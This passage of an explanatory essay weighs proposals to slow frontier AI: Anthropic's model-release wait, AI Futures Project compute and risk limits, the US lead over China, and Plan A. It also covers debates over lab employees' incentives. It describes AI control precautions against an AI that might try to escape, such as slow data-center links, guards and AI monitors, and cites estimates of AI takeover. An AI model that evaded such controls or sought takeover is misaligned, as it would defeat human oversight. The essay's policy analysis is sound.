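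The 14-day wait has a larger modelled effect because it applies again to each new model and targets the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic loses control. If all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would delay that point by six times 14 days, or 84 days. Lifland's figure of about four weeks is a third of that, which makes sense because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

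Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay. He objects most that Anthropic recommends the longer wait for everyone but will not adopt it alone. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

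Even the legal wait is only three and a half to five months. The agency would have to more than double it to provide the extra year that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk.

### Rules that would buy more time

The week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published a set of stronger rules that the US government could impose on American companies. Its authors describe them as tentative. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

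1. A temporary pause. Companies could use their chips only to serve customers, so they would still earn money but could not train better models. This would be a stopgap until one of the other rules was ready.
2. Fixed shares of computing power. Companies might have to spend at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
3. An age limit on the models used in AI research. The team's best guess is nine months, which is roughly 19 times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.
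4. A limit on risk. Outside assessors with the access of employees would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the company would have to stay below a set level.

The second option needs a way to tell safety research from capabilities research, and many projects are both. The team proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then pay for the work alone and share the results with all its competitors. Companies might still run safety experiments on outdated methods to avoid revealing their best ones, which would make the research less useful.

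Fixed shares also slow AI down mostly while models are still fairly weak, but an extra month is worth more once AI systems are more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. A limit on risk could work better because it would tighten as the danger grew and reward companies for choosing safer methods. But assessors would have to put numbers on a danger that nobody knows how to measure, and a hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Cheating on a risk limit would also be harder to prove than cheating on a share of computing power.

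The team's example of a risk limit shows how bad the team thinks the situation is. In the example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Limiting the risk from each of three companies to roughly 1% a month might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. US aviation rules, by contrast, allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The team calls its own limit enormously high and says that even this limit might be extremely difficult to meet.

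Any shared limit also needs a shared measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Altman hoped the companies could agree on common limits. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies also prepare text and data differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity would be more useful alongside the AI Futures Project's suggested measure, a combined score on many capability tests, some kept secret so that companies could not train for them.

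Lifland's group and Amodei disagree about which kind of rule to use first. Amodei favors blocking models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety. The group now prefers to cap the computing power spent on AI research, because it doubts that anyone can yet judge safety well enough to base a limit on it.

### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

A company can slow down alone for about as long as it is ahead, and American frontier companies are seldom far apart. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." A second delay of that length might have used up the rest.

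A law binding every American company would let them slow down together, using up the country's lead rather than any one company's. The country's lead is longer, but how much longer depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the estimate.

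Chinese developers save effort by following close behind the leaders. The best-known method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also read published research, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, or steal secrets. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

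That supports Kokotajlo's view that a US slowdown would slow China too. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is now four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that Chinese developers working alone would move at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead considerably but probably not eliminate it.

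The Institute for Progress's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much of the American lead such limits would use up. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that halved the computing power they spend on research would therefore lose about three months of their lead. The 5% rule would cut research computing to a tenth for a company that now spends half its chips on research, which would take away about 11 months. This calculation assumes the lead depends only on chips, so the figures are rough. They do suggest that the United States could keep mild limits in place for a long time without losing its lead, but severe ones only briefly.

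The lead could also grow. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed gaps in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would profit from rules that weaken foreign competitors, but its claim is consistent with the other estimate, which gives a 13-month lead without distillation. Stopping distillation completely will be hard. Anthropic has begun hiding its models' detailed reasoning, which it says has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around this. Chinese developers can also buy access through resellers, and AI companies can't hide the code that their models write for customers.

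Better security could further reduce the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. The AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slowed capabilities development while it hurried to protect its models from theft might reach dangerous levels of AI with a larger lead than one that raced.

On these estimates, slowing down at home could gain about a year, or perhaps two if the lead grew. Whether that is enough depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei thinks one or two years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with help from AI systems, and that the United States therefore needs a deal with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as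 slowly as it could without losing.

### What would Plan A do?

The deal the AI Futures Project has in mind is called Plan A. In the project's default scenario, superintelligence arrives in about 2030, so holding it back until 2040 would delay it by roughly ten years.

The agreement starts with chips, because neither government would have to trust the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. Under the plan, the two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed buyers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do. Finding the chips already in use is harder but possible. Most are in data centers that are as big as small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors can trace the rest through sales records. Both countries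 then move their chips to licensed data centers where each can audit the other. Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

The designers think China might accept because it is behind. It shares some of the worries about losing control of AI, and a deal that forces a tie is better for it than a race it is losing. The same reasoning makes the deal harder to sell in Washington while Trump thinks the United States is well ahead. The plan assumes a wise American government and requires only the other countries to behave as they realistically would.

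Once each side can see what the other is training, they set a ceiling on how capable any model may be. From the early 2030s they raise the ceiling together, at the same speed. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and anyone in the world can use them. Other countries join in return for a share of the benefits.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would rely mainly on *control*, meaning precautions that should hold even if an AI wanted to escape, so they would not need to be certain that such systems were aligned. The data centers' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people entering and leaving, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for anything suspicious.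 Under these precautions, a huge number of expert-level AIs would work on alignment for years.

The designers think people might become very confident in the result around 2040. If that happened, people would give aligned AI the final say over a few powers that could destroy civilization, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected officials and other human leaders would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence would come later, once there was a plan for aligning it too. Alexander writes that if the AIs then said it would take until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

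### Is Plan A realistic, and is it slow enough?

Many readers thought neither government would ever agree. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his survey of reactions, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because a worse version would still help. He thinks it would help a lot if the two countries verified each other's chips and opened up their research, even if they did nothing else.

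That answer is stronger than a general appeal to optimism because many parts of the plan, such as auditing data centers, would also be useful in a purely American slowdown. Some of the preparation would therefore be useful even if no deal came. The letter's signers asked for much the same preparation. But a partial deal has the dangers of a partial pause, including an overhang.

Other critics object to the plan's pace. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon see ten years of chip restrictions as a huge burden imposed to solve an imaginary problem. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to begin. Alexander replies that the plan would still bring far faster economic growth than its critics expect from an unrestricted AI industry. His reply assumes that AI could be that powerful, which Lee doubts, so anyone who shares Lee's view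 has a good reason to oppose Plan A. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, thinks it hands power to AI too quickly. Mowshowitz agrees and says the people who wrote it would also prefer to go more slowly. They chose the date because they thought an agreement could last that long.

Nate Soares expects alignment research under Plan A to reach wrong answers, and he doubts that people would heed the warning signs and stop. He would rather have a shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing a correct solution under pressure. He also thinks the employees' letter played down the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

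Plan A's designers are sympathetic to a shutdown but expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Companies and countries would gain only safety from a shutdown, whereas Plan A gives them growth and better AI while they wait. Soares can answer that those benefits are what make Plan A dangerous, because each time the ceiling on AI capabilities rises, everyone gets closer to a system they may not be able to control. A shutdown that held for 30 years would give researchers far more time than Plan A. But if the shutdown collapsed after five years, Plan A's steady progress could have left them with better models to study and more safety work done by the time the race resumed.

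## Does taking part speed up the race or weaken the case for a pause?

Any shutdown or version of Plan A would need support from people who now work at the companies building AI. But critics say that a safety-minded company brings more money, talent and competition into the race, so dangerous AI arrives sooner, and that its staff make a pause less likely when they tell politicians that nobody could achieve one. The expected-value formula includes the first harm as *s*, the risk that safety work adds by speeding up AI, but it leaves out the second.

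### How much does Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a race to sell chatbots. Some early investors seem to have believed that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier forward. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's reluctance was genuine, because the company lost out by waiting, but that other considerations eventually outweighed it. If Anthropic made a promise and broke it, he would count that against the company.

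By 2026 Anthropic was often ahead of its rivals. Amodei said the company lost much of a "several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, which implies that it had moved the frontier by months. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and writes that Anthropic has spent six years trying to balance this against its good influence on rivals and has surely made many mistakes.

A leading model can also help less careful developers through distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has cut the American lead over China by about half. If so, some of the help probably came from the models of companies that take safety seriously.

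Karnofsky expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. The 2022 delay partly supports this, because OpenAI started the chatbot race while Anthropic waited. But even a slight slowdown may matter. If those people's absence slowed progress by 5%, three years of development would take about two months longer.

The value of two months depends on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 40%, as in the worked example, and each year of safety work removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains:

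| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk added if dangerous AI arrives one month sooner | Two months sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

In the worked example, a program of about a thousand people removed 0.3 points more risk than it added. The larger group of everyone in the industry who worries about AI should remove more, but 0.7 points of added risk would still be substantial. The table also shows that it is hard to believe both that safety research is very productive and that a small speed-up is harmless, because the more researchers achieve in a month, the more harm it does to lose one. Losing a month in 2023 probably did less harm than losing one now would, if Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023.

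Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when a company's safety staff leave, it tends to move capabilities researchers into their jobs. The reverse may also happen, so a safety researcher who joins a company may free somebody else to make its models more capable. Karnofsky warns people about this if they are considering joining a company they distrust. This effect should matter less at a company that has too few people for the safety research it wants to do.

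Carlsmith thinks today's AI industry would be worse if Anthropic did not exist. He adds that anyone making this comparison has to imagine what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead. If most of them would be at OpenAI or Google, the race would go about as fast without Anthropic, and the leading companies might be less careful. If many would be doing safety research at universities or advising governments, Anthropic has taken people from that work. Habryka guesses that almost half of the people working seriously on AI safety are at Anthropic.

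### What would measure the effect?

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up AI, though researchers could collect some useful evidence. The simplest method would be to remove Anthropic's models from the record of capability test scores and see how much later another company reached each score. This would overstate Anthropic's effect by ignoring the work its researchers would otherwise have done on other companies' models, and understate it by ignoring any progress rivals made by copying Anthropic or hurrying to catch up.

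Rivals' reactions are easier to see when Anthropic stops. In June 2026 the government's order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days. If competitors brought releases forward to win Anthropic's customers, that would support Karnofsky's prediction that they would welcome its absence. This is a weak test because Anthropic kept doing research and everyone could expect it to return. The delay of its next training run from November to January is a better test. If OpenAI and Google slow their own plans during those weeks and nothing else explains it, Karnofsky was too pessimistic about rivals.

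Job records might be the most useful evidence. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and could ask each what they would have done otherwise. If most had competing offers from frontier developers, the company has mainly redistributed talent among those developers. Anthropic could publish the results without revealing technical secrets.

### Does calling a pause infeasible help to make it so?

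Taking part could easily do more harm by weakening the case for a pause than by speeding up the race. In the worked example, a lasting slowdown reduces risk by 30 points, while safety work during the race reduces it by 0.27 points. If the people doing that work lowered the chance of a lasting slowdown by 0.9 percentage points, they would cancel out its benefit.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. People can debate whether a pause is desirable on its merits, but whether it is feasible depends on what governments and companies do, and some of them listen to Amodei. In a trust game, each side acts on what it expects of the other, so a confident prediction that everyone will race can help cause the race. Carlsmith warns about such self-fulfilling prophecies. He thinks that opponents of restraint who admit it might be necessary for survival are in effect saying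 that, if it is, "our plan is to die". A prediction that everyone will race has much less effect on a rival who would race regardless.

Habryka thinks the damage began in 2023, when most of the field chose to ask for conditional commitments instead of a direct slowdown. He thinks this decision did the most to determine where people in AI safety went to work, and says that organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, became the most prestigious employers. He also says that nearly every policymaker he has seen think seriously about the subject concludes that preventing superintelligence is the top priority.

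Karnofsky replied that governments had shown even less interest in slowing AI directly. This has not persuaded Habryka, who points out that members of Congress, including Bernie Sanders, have proposed halting data center construction. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, but the governor vetoed it.

Karnofsky is right that modest rules have become law and a deliberate slowdown has not. But that doesn't answer Habryka's complaint that modest rules received most of the effort. If they did, we would expect more of them to become law even if the two approaches were equally promising. A fairer comparison would look at how much each approach achieved for the people and money it had, and nobody has published one.

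In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe, so public opinion was probably not the main obstacle to a pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 drew an unusual mix of supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. More than a year later, neither the United States nor China has moved toward the prohibition the statement called for.

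A campaigner can take this as evidence that the cause has public support but lacks influential insiders. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and a person can oppose superintelligence without caring enough to change their vote. In September 2026, several company heads asked for a slower pace and Trump called their worries a hoax, which also counts against the idea that insiders only have to speak up. However, they were asking for pacing rather than a ban, and only three months have passed.

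### Who can ask for a slowdown, and how much can they ask for?

The quick endorsements of Amodei's September essay partly support Karnofsky's view that a draw is most credible when the leader proposes it. But a leader also has a reason to freeze the race while it is ahead, and David Sacks and the Global Times suspected that motive. Such skeptics may find it easier to believe an employee who resigns, or a company that is behind and has little to gain.

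A company can also lose influence by asking for too much. Karnofsky recalls a short period when many people in AI safety wanted governments to require a license to develop advanced AI. He believes that if Anthropic had supported this, it would have lost a great deal of credibility and no licensing system would have followed. He was not involved in the decision and offers no evidence for this belief. Carlsmith thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic did, but he worries that badly judged efforts at restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

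Karnofsky expects any dramatic change in political will to come more from new evidence or a visible incident than from further statements. "A lot of people have said a lot of stuff," he told 80,000 Hours. The effect of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident fits this fairly well. But people still have to explain what an incident means, and without researchers willing to describe this one as a sign of something worse, the attack might have been treated as an ordinary security failure.

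### Has anyone slowed down a valuable technology before?

Grace disputes that people always build a technology once it becomes valuable, an assumption behind many claims that a pause is infeasible. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a treaty to stop one another. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

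Grace also thinks a slowdown needs less coordination than people assume when they picture a world government or an agreement that every country is constantly tempted to break. People coordinate on many things without either. They hardly ever eat sand, because almost nobody would gain by it, and they don't wear Victorian clothes to work, because it would look strange. If researchers came to believe that building a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, many would stop without a treaty. Short of that, they could refuse to work on dangerous projects, funders could move their money, and chipmakers could change whom they sell to. Grace adds that officials don't need to understand AI well to slow it down, since regulations often obstruct complicated projects by accident.

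Her examples are good evidence that slowing a technology is possible, but they are less helpful for judging the odds with AI. Strep vaccines and cloning never had several of the world's richest companies behind them, and no government thought that coming second would be a military disaster. Her strongest point may be her suspicion that people who worry about AI treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless, when a delay of a few years could be very valuable.

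*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* asks why the effective altruism and AI safety communities have not made slowing down a top priority. Grace suggests several reasons unrelated to evidence. Trying to slow other people's projects is uncomfortable, and some of those people are friends. Working out how to build a mind is fascinating. People who admire technology dislike sounding like Luddites, and some hope AI will arrive in time to extend their lives.

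### Do insiders hide their support for stopping?

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI startup Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe made a harsher accusation in 2023. They said that too many people in AI safety privately wanted AI progress to stop but avoided saying so because they thought others would take them less seriously. According to Leahy and Gabe, these people instead supported scaling policies and chose their words carefully. The two call this lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs.

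Pause advocates say this also made their work harder. When they told politicians and investors that AI progress should stop, they heard that most safety experts disagreed. Companies could then present a moratorium as extreme and scaling policies as the sensible middle. People who kept quiet because a moratorium sounded extreme helped preserve that impression.

Readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide what they would prefer. Another asked whether most people at the organizations in question believed that progress should stop, since they may disagree with Leahy and Gabe rather than be lying. The accusation is also unfair to some of the best-known defenders of scaling policies. Karnofsky had written that he would pause AI if it were up to him. Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe singled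 out for his silence, explained his views on a pause at about the same time.

Still, some insiders did soften their public statements. One reader cited Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but when a senator asked him about this, he talked about jobs. After another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman answered that it was causing "significant harm to the world".

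Jacob Coxon made a similar charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a thread quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know, but he named no one.

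Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

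Hubinger's reply shows that a senior employee can be very candid about the danger without leaving. But Leahy and Gabe asked specifically that people who think AI progress should stop also say so. Someone can warn loudly about extinction and still leave politicians believing that the experts see no alternative to continuing.

### How much should readers discount what insiders say?

People who own shares in an AI company become richer if it keeps racing successfully. Wiblin told Karnofsky that the Karnofsky family's stake in Anthropic, through Karnofsky's marriage to its president, was worth tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called this "a totally legitimate concern" and said that listeners shouldn't trust him. He said he had never cared much about money and that Anthropic's success would not change how he lived, but he did not expect anyone to take his word for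 it.

He advises asking what a speaker knows and what might be distorting their judgment. He thinks money is a serious source of bias, but that ideology and personal history can bias people too. Campaigners may also find it hard to abandon a cause on which they have built their reputations, though they have far less money at stake and few could become millionaires from their position.

Carlsmith also took Anthropic equity, though he tries to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. A reader of his announcement asked why he would accept the shares at all. Carlsmith helps write the description of how Claude should think and behave, and he might one day conclude that training or releasing Claude further is unsafe. The reader thought it a basic precaution to make sure he would not lose a fortune by saying so. That seems right, and it would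 cost a company little to offer its safety staff this protection.

Besides money, publication rules and social pressure could keep an employee quiet. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed. He expects social pressure too. He says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as much as he wants. He also sees a danger that the field will become less willing to criticize Anthropic because the company employs so many people who worry about AI.

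Readers can allow for bias by checking whether a claim serves the speaker's employer. Hubinger's statement that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence goes against its commercial interest, so it deserves extra weight. When an Anthropic employee says that a pause is infeasible, or that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, the conclusion suits the employer and readers should be more skeptical. Either claim could still be true, and people who don't work at AI companies, such as Greenblatt, have reached similar conclusions about the value of work inside them.

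### Should a worried employee resign?

Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he found its safety efforts sincere. But he told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

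In the longer version of his thread printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon also explains why his former colleagues stay. He says that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. Coxon considers this an arrogant gamble. He thinks that anyone who tries to rush alignment should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He was hopeful about an agreement on pace between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more achievable, though preventing a global race might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models.

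Carlsmith shares many of these beliefs but made the opposite choice. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify it. He thinks the only acceptable reason to build superintelligence is that somebody else otherwise will. One reader thought his announcement read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he lobby for a treaty instead.

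In reply to this kind of objection, Carlsmith points out that a company can support restraint from the inside by publishing evidence of danger, trying out good practices and arguing for regulation. He is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing this even when it would cripple its business. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

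The two men's jobs partly explain their different choices. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his leaving slowed the race a little without reducing safety research. Carlsmith works on how a model should behave, and if he left, the company might replace him with someone less worried. A capabilities researcher who fears catastrophe therefore has a stronger case for leaving, or at least for changing teams, than a safety researcher does. Coxon did not expect his resignation alone to slow the race, but he hoped to add another insider's warning.

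Coxon's departure drew attention and prompted Hubinger's admission. Four days later Amodei published his call for a slower pace. Coxon deserves little credit for that, since well over a thousand employees had already signed a letter in July and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks. A person can also send a message by resigning only once. Somebody who stays can keep warning people and will see things that outsiders can't, but the company can limit what they reveal.

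### Can people support both?

Karnofsky hopes that the campaigners succeed. He told 80,000 Hours that people who try to alarm the public to win strong international regulation are doing something good, although he thinks some of them are ineffective. When Wiblin asked him to choose between that approach and gradual improvements, he gave what he called "the wussy 'I like both' answer". The two approaches can help each other, because a frightened public pushes companies to adopt modest safety measures, and companies that try those measures discover problems that an ambitious law would otherwise run into. Carlsmith also supports both, since many plans for slowing AI down are meant to give technical safety work more time.

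The political objection is mainly a reason for insiders to be more outspoken. A safety researcher who says publicly that they would support an enforced pause may raise *x*, the formula's chance of a lasting slowdown, while continuing to do the research that *c* measures. Making the statement takes little time, but they could lose influence with their managers. That risk is greatest at the companies that care least about safety, where Shlegeris's ten worried employees would be working.

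Greenblatt has less to lose by being outspoken because he works at a non-profit. He can consistently favor work on Plans C and D while also pushing for Plan A, which he thinks is unlikely, because the benefit of pushing depends on how much it raises the chance of Plan A. Raising that chance from 5% to 6% is as valuable as raising it from 50% to 51%.
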